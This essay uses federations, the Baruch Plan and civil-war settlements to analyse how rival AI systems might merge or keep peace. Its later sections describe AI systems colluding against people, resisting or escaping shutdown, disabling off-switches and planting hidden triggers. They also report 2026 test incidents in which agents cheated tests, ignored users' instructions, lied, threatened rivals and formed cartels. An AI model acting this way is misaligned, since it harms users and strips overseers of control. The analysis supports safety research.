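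The early US federal government was strong only when enough states supported it. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania resisted a federal tax on whiskey. President Washington sent about 13,000 militiamen from four states against them, and the revolt collapsed with almost no fighting. But in 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to supply militia for a war with Britain that they opposed, and the federal government could not make them. Twenty years later South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void and began to raise volunteers. Congress authorised the president to use force and lowered the tariffs at the same time, and South Carolina backed down.

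### What brought the states in

In *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, Volden (2004) recounts the political scientist William Riker's argument that federations begin as a bargain between leaders who have military aims or want to expand. The American case seems to fit, since Britain held forts on the states' territory and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade.

But the threat does not explain everything. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The "Security Dilemma" and the Constitution of 1787* (2023) points out that the Constitution's opponents also wanted a stronger union against outside enemies. The Constitution's supporters won by turning an argument about their particular reforms into one about whether the union would survive. Opponents could reply, as the Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* notes, that an alliance of thirteen sovereign republics had already beaten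 the British Empire. A common enemy can also produce an alliance instead of a merger. NATO's members faced the Soviet Union for forty years without giving up their own armies.

If Riker is right, a merger of all the strongest AI powers will be hard to achieve, because no outsider would be left for them to fear. They would have to merge out of fear of one another or of a catastrophe that threatened them all. A merger of some against the rest is easier to imagine, but it would shift power as suddenly as a new alliance does and could provoke an attack for the same reason.

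### Why the union broke down

The terms of 1787 protected slavery. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and three fifths of the enslaved population counted towards a state's seats in the House of Representatives. For decades Congress also kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal, which let the South block laws in the Senate. California's admission in 1850 ended that balance, and by 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states.

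Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying a single slave state, and he promised not to touch slavery where it already existed. In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred it from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Seven states had already seceded, and none came back. Their leaders' reasoning was close to the reasoning behind a preventive war. They expected the free states to keep growing, so they gave little weight to promises that a stronger majority might later abandon.

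The member states also disagreed about who had the final say. As *The Philadelphian system* notes, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that sovereignty still belonged to the people of each state, while Daniel Webster of Massachusetts held that it belonged to a national majority. The Constitution did not say whether a state could leave. When the secession crisis came, the federal army had only about 16,000 men, and the seceding states could build armies from their militias and the federal arsenals they seized. The Civil War killed at least 620,000 soldiers and ended slavery, under which four million people were held in 1860.

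The militias had made it safer for states to join the union, and they later helped eleven states fight it. Members of an AI union would face the same trade-off if they kept their own forces in reserve. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the system could work between nations. The American states started with advantages that rival AI powers may lack, including similar laws and a war they had just won together.

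### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. His plan built on a report by American officials and scientists, who had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear plants run by governments. The authority would run the plants and spread them among many countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would have similar plants on theirs. Baruch added that violators must be punished without fail, and that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

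Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite sequence. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all of them within three months, and work out controls afterwards. It also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each proposal would have left the other side weaker during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and a friendly majority at the United Nations. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether anyone was secretly building more. The commission considering the plans approved the American one in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

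We can't tell whether a fairer order of steps would have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one, so he may have refused any version. But an AI leader that invited its rivals to stop first and share control later would be making much the same offer as Baruch, and its rivals would have the same reason to distrust it.

### Disarming after a civil war

Civil wars provide more cases, because ending one by agreement usually means merging two armies. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 percent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Two states can make peace and withdraw behind their own borders, but a government and its rebels have to disband their forces while no neutral party can protect them.

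Enemies often agreed on everything else. Seventeen of the 41 wars led to formal talks, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. But only eight wars ended in a successful settlement. Outside powers guaranteed six of these, and no guaranteed settlement failed. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, 33 ended in outright victory. In the two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, neither side had a loyal army to disband, and both had fought with forces whose support they could buy.

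Control of the army could matter more than political power. During the talks over Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather keep the army and give his opponent every seat in parliament than the reverse. His side signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops in the country until a new government took over.

Six guaranteed settlements is a small sample, and outside powers may have offered guarantees where peace was already likely. The guarantees also did not secure permanent peace. War returned to Sudan in 1983, eleven years after its settlement. Syria guaranteed Lebanon's 1976 agreement, but its troops were fighting a Lebanese faction two years later and did not leave until 2005. In a later book on wars up to 1992, Walter still finds that such conflicts rarely end in agreement without active outside help. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution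 of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether the guarantee has to be forceful. El Salvador's rebels disarmed in 1992 under a United Nations mission too small to defend them.

In Walter's account, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and some visible sign that it will act, such as troops already on the ground. A government could fill this role for two companies, but no outsider could fill it for the two strongest AI powers, so they would have to build their guarantor themselves.

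### One system instead of two

AI developers could avoid the dangers of disarming by merging their projects before any of them has a powerful system to give up. Torges compares this with building separate but compatible systems, which would be easier. He thinks one joint system would be safer because there would be no second system to bargain with and the agreement would be harder to break. Merging would also end the race between the partners.

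But Torges suspects that developers will often prefer compatible systems to a joint project. An agreement on compatibility largely enforces itself, while a joint project has to keep former rivals working together, which gets harder with each additional partner. Torges knows of no case of parties merging their projects to solve a coordination problem. Parties usually start joint projects for other reasons. Britain joined America's wartime atomic bomb project because it could not build a bomb alone, and European countries shared the physics laboratory CERN because none could afford one. He is most hopeful about a small number of private developers who understand what is at stake, and less hopeful about national projects.

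The atomic project also shows the risk of letting one country host the work. Britain had contributed scientists and research, but the plants and most of the staff were in the United States. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the results. Partners in a joint AI project would want its chips and model weights spread across several countries, so that no host could cut the others off.

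### Combining two sets of goals

Two existing AI systems could merge by building a successor that pursues both systems' goals. Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) compares them to two companies. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the owners then have to keep watching the managers. Two AI systems would only have to check, while building the successor, that it would pursue the agreed mix of goals. Dai expects this check to be much easier than verifying what program an existing rival is running.

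The mix could reflect each side's chance of winning a war, as the writer Scott Alexander proposes in a passage quoted in *Values handshakes*. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of resources, A would win a war with probability 0.70, and the war would destroy 20 units. Fighting is worth 56 to A and 24 to B. Both do better if they instead build a successor that spends 70 units on A's goals and 30 on B's. They can gain still more if their goals are partly compatible. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from trade through compromise*, one group wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals and another wants to leave nature alone. If the first group chooses the methods that disturb nature least, each side gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

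A successor told to weigh A's goals at 70 and B's at 30 won't necessarily divide resources 70 to 30. Suppose each side values every unit of resources equally. A unit spent on A's goals then adds 0.7 to the weighted total and a unit spent on B's adds only 0.3, so the successor spends everything on A, and B would have done better to fight. The weights produce a 70–30 split if each side values every doubling of its resources equally, because each extra unit then matters less to A than the one before. Parties with other goals would need to write the split itself into the deal or let the successor draw lots.

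Tying shares to strength also gives both sides a reason to arm before they sign. If B spends 5 units on weapons and raises its chance of winning to 40 percent, it gets 38 of the remaining 95 units instead of 30. A can restore the old odds by spending 5 units too, but then B gets 27 and A gets 63, so both end up with less than if neither had armed. They could avoid this by basing the shares on their strength at some past date, or by agreeing early, while neither knows who will be stronger.

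### Why the weights have to move

Fixed weights have another flaw if the two parties expect different things to happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves this for a machine that serves two parties, such as two nations that share a powerful AI system. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, so that one party can expect to gain only if the other expects to lose, the machine must judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs. The machine must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the machine then observes.

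Suppose A starts with a weight of 0.70 and B with 0.30. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new chip factory will open on time, and B thinks there is a 60 percent chance. If it does open on time, A's weight becomes 0.70 × 0.20, or 0.14, and B's becomes 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18. Dividing each by their total gives A 44 percent of the weight and B 56 percent. If they gave the same odds for a second event and it also happened, A's share would fall to 21 percent.

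*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why both sides would sign such a deal, using a cake as an example. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If a robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27. No robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can give both of them an expected 27.

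However, they cannot both be right. Whatever the true odds, one gets 30 and the other nothing, while halving the cake would have given them a total of 40. Moving weights make a deal more attractive to sign, which could be valuable if the alternative is an arms race, but they do so by letting each party bet on its own judgement. The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still isn't persuaded by them. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A should learn from B before betting against B.

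Critch lists further problems that a real negotiation would have to solve. A party could exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, misreport its beliefs, or try to make its own predictions come true. A party that has lost most of its weight also has a strong incentive to leave, so the deal holds only if such parties keep their word or can no longer fight.

### An enforcer that rivals could trust with weapons

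A speculative argument from 2026 combines these ideas. It holds that rivals have never had an enforcer they all trusted with the necessary force, but that AI systems could build one. They could train it together, inspect one another's weights, and keep the enforcer's weights in joint custody so that no system could change them alone. They could also make the enforcer follow the same rules indefinitely, unlike a human government.

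On this view, political leaders would accept a joint enforcer because they would already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and because they might otherwise be defeated within months. Agreements could start small, but if all sides prefer a settlement to the risk of a later war, they should eventually want to put all their weapons under the enforcer's control permanently.

One objection is that a government that expects to lose everything within months may attack before the deal is ready. The outcome depends on whether AI makes trustworthy agreements easier to reach before it lets a government win alone, and there is no evidence yet about which will come first.

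Even if the parties had time, one of them could plant a hidden trigger in the enforcer during training, and inspecting the weights might not reveal it. Each party could separately run the whole training process, using the same data and starting point. If the final weights matched, neither had tampered with its own run. They would still have to search the shared data for anything that could plant a trigger.

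The systems may not need perfect verification before they merge. Suppose B gets 30 from an honest merger, nothing if A has rigged the enforcer, and 24 from fighting. B should merge if it thinks the chance of rigging is below 20 percent, which is also the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy half the prize, B should merge if it thinks the chance is below 50 percent.

But it assumes the alternative is war. If B could live in peace beside A by spending 3 of its 30 units on defence, it should accept a merger only if the chance of rigging is below 10 percent. Real parties may be even more cautious. Walter argues that groups in a civil war often reject a disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe, because they could be annihilated if it fails.

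Each party also has to say what it wants and has reasons to lie. A party that would accept a small concession can claim to need a large one. This matters less if the successor only divides resources, since B can then decide how to use its 30 units without proving anything about its goals. The parties would give up some of the gains from a compromise tailored to their goals, but they would have fewer claims to check.

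### The halfway point

Disarming in small steps would reduce what a party could gain by cheating at any one step. Suppose A has 70 units of force and B has 30, and both hand over the same fraction to the enforcer at each step. Assume also that strengths add up and the larger force wins.

| Share handed over | A keeps | B keeps | Enforcer has | Whom the enforcer could defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
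| 0% | 70 | 30 | 0 | Nobody |
| 30% | 49 | 21 | 30 | B alone |
| 45% | 38.5 | 16.5 | 45 | Either one, but not both together |
| 60% | 28 | 12 | 60 | Both together |

Early on, A could still overpower both the enforcer and B at little risk, so B depends on A's good faith. The enforcer can restrain A once the two sides have handed over about 41 percent of their force. Once they have handed over more than half, they can no longer overrule it even together. They should finish testing the enforcer before that point, but a sabotaged enforcer could behave perfectly until then.

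Civil war armies have no such schedule, because the national army they are joining is made up of former enemies, and each side fears the other will control it. A truly neutral enforcer could be the guarantor that Walter's belligerents lacked. It would remove the need for the parties to trust each other, but only if they trusted it completely.

### Terms that cannot be changed

The parties that are strongest when a merger is signed have the most influence over its terms, and the merger can preserve those terms long after the balance of strength has changed. The American founders gave every state two senators, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule still holds, although California now has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming, while Virginia had only about twelve times as many as Delaware at the founding.

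An AI enforcer could preserve a bad bargain even more effectively, because nobody could revolt against it. If its makers were loyal to a few political leaders, those leaders could take almost everything and keep it. The parties could limit the damage by restricting the enforcer to stopping attacks and leaving everything else open to change. They would also need an amendment process that no single party could control. But any provision for change gives someone a chance to undo the deal, and an expiry date would restart the race.

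Whether the risk of merging is worth taking depends partly on how the danger of war changes over time. If separate powers face a 2 percent chance of a ruinous war every year, they have an 87 percent chance of one within a century. A merger with a 25 percent chance of permanent disaster would then be safer. If the yearly risk starts at 2 percent but halves every decade, the chance that such a war ever happens is only about 33 percent. The choice would then be much closer, and if people could recover from the war, they might do better to keep the powers separate.

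### The case for many separate powers

*The polarity problem* raises the hope that, if powerful AI systems stay separate, some of them would side with people. Separate systems can also discover one another's mistakes. If one adopts a disastrous policy, the others can refuse to follow it, and people can compare the results. A subtle flaw in a single enforcer would affect everything it governs, and no other system would be left to demonstrate an alternative.

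Deudney cites John Locke's view that it is worse to be at the mercy of one man with 100,000 others at his command than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. Locke was arguing against absolute monarchs, but his comparison applies just as well to an enforcer that commands every weapon. The comparison is less persuasive if the separate men are likely to destroy the country while fighting each other.

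The parties could try to stop between these extremes, as the American states did. In the table, an enforcer with 45 percent of all force can restrain either party but not both, so A could not conquer B, and the enforcer could not rule them if they resisted together. But A and B would both have to notice an abuse by the enforcer and agree to act against it, and if they agreed to rob everyone else, the enforcer could not stop them.

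With such unequal parties, this arrangement works only while the enforcer has between 41 and 50 percent of the total. If A's own force then grew by a fifth, A would be stronger than the enforcer. The enforcer would need B's help to stop A, and B, like any bystander, would have to decide whether to give it.

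## Where humans stand in a peace among AI systems

Arrangements that let AI systems keep peace with one another may also let them act together against people. Suppose A has 40 units of force, B has 35 and people have 25, and the larger force wins. A could defeat B alone, so B needs people on its side, and A has reason to offer them more than B does. If inspections and a joint enforcer let A and B trust each other completely, neither needs people's help any more, and together they could take the 25 units and divide them. But people would also be in danger if A and B stayed enemies, because a war between them could kill everyone nearby.

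How serious this is depends on whom the systems act for. If they negotiate for human owners, people are on every side of the deal, and the main danger is that a system gives away too much, as some of the Claude agents did when they settled their dispute with a contest and dropped their users' instructions. If AI systems pursue goals of their own, people may still be one of the parties, with their own forces and something to trade. Or the systems may settle everything among themselves, and people will get whatever the systems leave them. An owner who can't follow the negotiations may not notice when a system starts pursuing its own goals instead of the owner's.

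### Law among AI systems

Some people hope that the property rights and courts AI systems might need to deal with one another would also protect humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They point out that human law protects animals only in ways that suit people. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, so an AI system might likewise take people's property without losing the trust of other AI systems.

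Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to have ways of building trust that people could not share. Two systems might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third that both trust. People could be invited to take part, but they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare laws that leave people in charge of such systems to a city charter that gives all power to mice. The charter would not last, though nobody can predict how the city's human residents would take over.

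The comparison to a farmer and a hen leaves out promises, because the farmer has made none to the hen. An AI system that broke its contracts with people would give rival systems some evidence that it might break contracts with them too. This evidence would matter most if AI systems still could not verify each other's intentions, which is an unsolved problem.

AI systems might also hesitate to take people's resources because doing so could set a precedent. Suppose five equally strong systems hold 18 units of resources each and people hold 10. If the systems divide the people's share, each ends up with 20. But if dividing it establishes that the strong may rob anyone who falls far enough behind, a system that falls behind later could lose everything. Protecting people is then the better rule for any system that sees more than a 10 percent chance of falling behind.

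However, the systems could avoid this risk by protecting every AI system, even the weakest, but no people. Human societies have often drawn such lines, as the Haudenosaunee League did between its members and its neighbours. The argument for leaving people out is therefore plausible, but it assumes that the AI systems don't care about people. People may be able to influence whether they do, because people still decide which AI systems to build and how to train them.

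### Bargaining from weakness

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. An AI system that wanted to preserve itself might keep a deal with people while it was too weak to overpower them, but probably not for longer. They think an invasive species is a better comparison for such a system than a predator, which needs its prey and so has reason not to hunt it to extinction. An invasive species often doesn't need the native species it displaces, and AI systems might not need people, since companies design them to do what people do.

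In the bargaining model, people's position could weaken quickly. An AI system with a 60 percent chance of winning a fight and a loss from fighting equal to 10 percent of the prize would let people keep up to half of the prize. If its chance of winning rises to 95 percent and its loss falls to 2 percent, people can keep at most 7 percent.

Having several AI systems might not protect people better than having one. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be rational for two systems to collude whenever both could reach their goals more easily at people's expense. AI systems may also cooperate more easily than people do, partly because they communicate faster. Even a powerful system that sided with people could fail to protect them, because an attacker can choose the attack that is hardest to defend against.

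These arguments are strongest when AI systems leave people alone only because they fear what people could do. A system that valued human welfare would offer people better terms than they could win through their own strength. A system without such values might still spare people if it gained more from trading with them than from robbing them.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should give some AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI system today is property, and its owner can change or delete it at will. If their goals differ, the owner has a strong reason to delete or retrain the system, and the system has a strong reason to resist.

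Salib and Goldstein model relations between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A simple right not to be deleted is an unreliable solution, because everything it gives the AI systems is taken from people. For such a right to keep the peace, the systems must get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting back, and people must get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, there is enough to share, but if it is worth only 3,999, no division satisfies both.

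Trade can leave both humans and AI systems better off. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce this contract but not a promise never to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to punish it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

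Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally only require more trades. But with enough impatience, no number of trades is sufficient. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the reduction per trade is below 0.06 percent. Parties that traded thousands of times a day could easily meet that condition, so this objection does not defeat the argument.

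A larger problem is that a successful attacker in the model gains 5,000 only once, while trade brings gains forever. In reality, the winner could keep using the chips and power stations it had captured. A patient AI system would therefore compare its long-run gains with people's help to its long-run gains with their resources, so patience alone would not make it prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell even to a system that does everything better than they do. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do taxes she could do herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But if it was short of energy, it would compete with people for something they need to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such a system would have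 reason to seize the energy and let people starve.

Even when trade is worthwhile, people may not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum post, notes that people still keep horses, but far fewer than before the car, and that no law of economics guarantees wages above a given level. Trade also tends to go badly for sellers when the buyer is able to rob them.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these cases involved people of similar abilities, and even among them trade doesn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although they were among each other's largest trading partners.

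Their model treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another. If there were several separate systems, they could trade with each other, so people would have to compete with them as trading partners. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also proposes legal rights for AI systems, argues that those rights would protect the systems from one another too. That protection could give them a reason to uphold human law as long as they distrusted each other and had no court of their own.

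*The Many Kings Problem* (2026), a working paper by an independent researcher, argues that people's survival would depend on politics among AI systems and on who could settle disputes over final authority. Strong AI rivals might accept people as judges because people were too weak to take that authority for themselves. Once the rivals could build a joint enforcer, they would no longer need human judges.

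Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous by letting them grow rich. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to rights, such as keeping records of computing use and giving regulators copies of a system's weights. They oppose rights to privacy, unlimited copying or self-improvement. *Against Coercion* would make a system's ownership of its weights inalienable, which could be hard to reconcile with giving regulators copies.

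*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the worry that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system by arguing that courts already balance conflicting human rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. However, a system with rivals could resist even a temporary shutdown, because they may overtake it during a month offline.

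### A scenario with three superhuman systems

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a peace that AI systems negotiate largely without consulting people. As fiction, it can't show how likely such a peace is, but it makes the steps and assumptions easy to examine.

At the start, three American companies and one Chinese company are racing to build superhuman AI. One American system, Agent-4, secretly pursues its own goals and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The leading Chinese system also has its own goals. The two join forces, and the Chinese system becomes much more capable and takes the name Deep-2. The other two American companies merge around Elara-3, which does serve its makers. The American government orders Agent-4 shut down, but it escapes and offers its services to other governments. More than a dozen accept,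 including those of Russia, India and Brazil.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain influence over weapons and encourage hostility towards the United States. After Iran attacks an American company's data centre, the two systems propose a settlement to Elara-3, under which they would leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe.

| System | Governments it works with | Share of space | What those governments learn |
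|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | China | 50% | Only the public arms control treaty |
| Agent-4 | More than a dozen others | 25% | Only the public arms control treaty |
| Elara-3 | The United States and its allies | 25% | The highest levels of the American government learn of the whole deal |

The three systems design an enforcer, Consensus-1, that has to run on most of the world's AI chips. This requires new chips, which take nearly a year to make. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the economy suffers badly. The deal holds, and people eventually live in great comfort and settle part of space. But Elara-3 also helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late that the systems advising them had betrayed them.

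The terms depend heavily on each side's attitude to risk. Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, yet they get three quarters of space. If Elara-3's side had the other 90 percent and war did no damage, it should accept this only if it valued a guaranteed quarter of space at least 90 percent as much as all of it. In the scenario, the terms are explained by Elara-3 and the people it represents being averse to both war and gambling, while the other two would risk destruction for a chance at everything. A system that faithfully represents cautious people may therefore give up a large share of space for peace.

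The outcome also depends on Elara-3 being honest and having the support of the country with the most chips. Agent-4 and Deep-2 happen to care little about Earth, and would probably have demanded very different terms if they had wanted its land or energy. The three systems also succeed in giving Consensus-1 the goals they intended. The scenario's main author, named only as Steven, says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

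Steven concedes that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, and says he chose the version in which it holds partly because it was easier to model. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic. Even in this hopeful version, most governments approve an enforcer whose real purpose they don't know, and the American public never gets a say in how space is divided.

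### Coordination without permission

The AI agents that coordinated without permission in 2026 had much smaller aims. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately in a cybersecurity test, but that coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. At least one of them cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in separate test runs had coordinated with each other.

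These incidents do not show that AI systems are plotting to seize power. The OpenAI agents were trying to get the answers to their test, and they were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer hacking tasks than usual.

Anderson worries more about what different kinds of training could produce. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to the group. More training of this kind could help agents cooperate on useful work, but could also make them more willing to join a group that was doing something wrong.

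Training agents to resist one another can cause conflict. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied to and threatened its rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to the resistance training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out. Claude also formed illegal cartels in the same competition, so training for resistance does not reliably prevent collusion.

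Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by making agents more or less cooperative. They want an agent that will keep fair deals with rivals but refuse deals, such as the price-fixing in Anthropic's simulated market, that harm its owner or bystanders. Developers could have another AI model penalise harmful deals during training, but Anderson warns that agents might only learn to hide their bad behaviour better.

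Testing agents one at a time would not be enough. Anderson cites research in which agents that accept human correction individually do not accept it as a group. A developer would have to test its agents together, ideally with the other developers' systems they would negotiate with.

### Deals that people can read and refuse

One safeguard would be to let AI systems propose deals but require people to approve them. The main drawback is delay. Suppose two systems are in a standoff with a 2 percent chance of an accidental clash every hour. If people take a day to review the deal that would end it, the chance of a clash during the review is 38 percent. A one-hour review reduces that to 2 percent, but few people could judge a complicated deal in an hour.

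People could let AI systems agree immediately to steps that are easy to reverse, such as a pause in cyberattacks, but require human approval for permanent terms. But a pause would favour a party that had just seized something, much as the arbitration Athens offered while besieging Potidaea would have favoured Athens. People could reduce this problem by allowing a pause only if both sides withdrew to their earlier positions.

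The AI Futures Project points out that an AI system that defers to people on important decisions will act more slowly than one that doesn't. If only some owners insisted on reviewing deals, their systems would be at a disadvantage. A treaty could require the same minimum delay for everyone, but a system that had escaped its owner's control would ignore the requirement.

A veto is also of little use to people who can't understand what they are approving. People could let AI systems make agreements in plain terms to divide resources or limit weapons, but forbid them to build a joint successor whose goals nobody could check. This would protect people from something like Consensus-1, but it would also weaken the guarantee of peace.

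Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some of the most promising ways to prevent war depend on it. If a program checks one system's war plan on a sealed computer, neither the rival nor human inspectors can see the plan. Two systems could use the same secrecy to plan against people. Auditors from both sides could check the program before it runs and limit what it can send out, though they might miss a hidden message.

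People could also use other AI systems to examine proposed deals. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict events rather than pursue goals. It would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and people would block any action above an agreed level of risk. This is still a research plan, and each check would take time and computing power. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, since closely related models may fail together.

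A human veto would be more likely to work if AI systems still risked something by ignoring it. Salib and Goldstein note that even an unreliable off-switch would help. Suppose an AI system has a 0.95 chance of winning a fight, and fighting would lose it 0.02 of what is at stake. The largest share people could keep without giving the system a reason to fight is 0.07. If an off-switch would stop the system 30 percent of the time, its chance of winning drops to about 0.67 and that share rises to about 0.36. But the system would also have a strong reason to disable the switch before negotiations began, so people would need to protect it at least as well as they protect their weapons.

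Slower AI development would leave more time to build and test these safeguards. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. That would postpone the benefits as well as the dangers, and every leading developer would have to take part. If one continued in secret, its system could dictate terms before the others had agreed on how people should review them.
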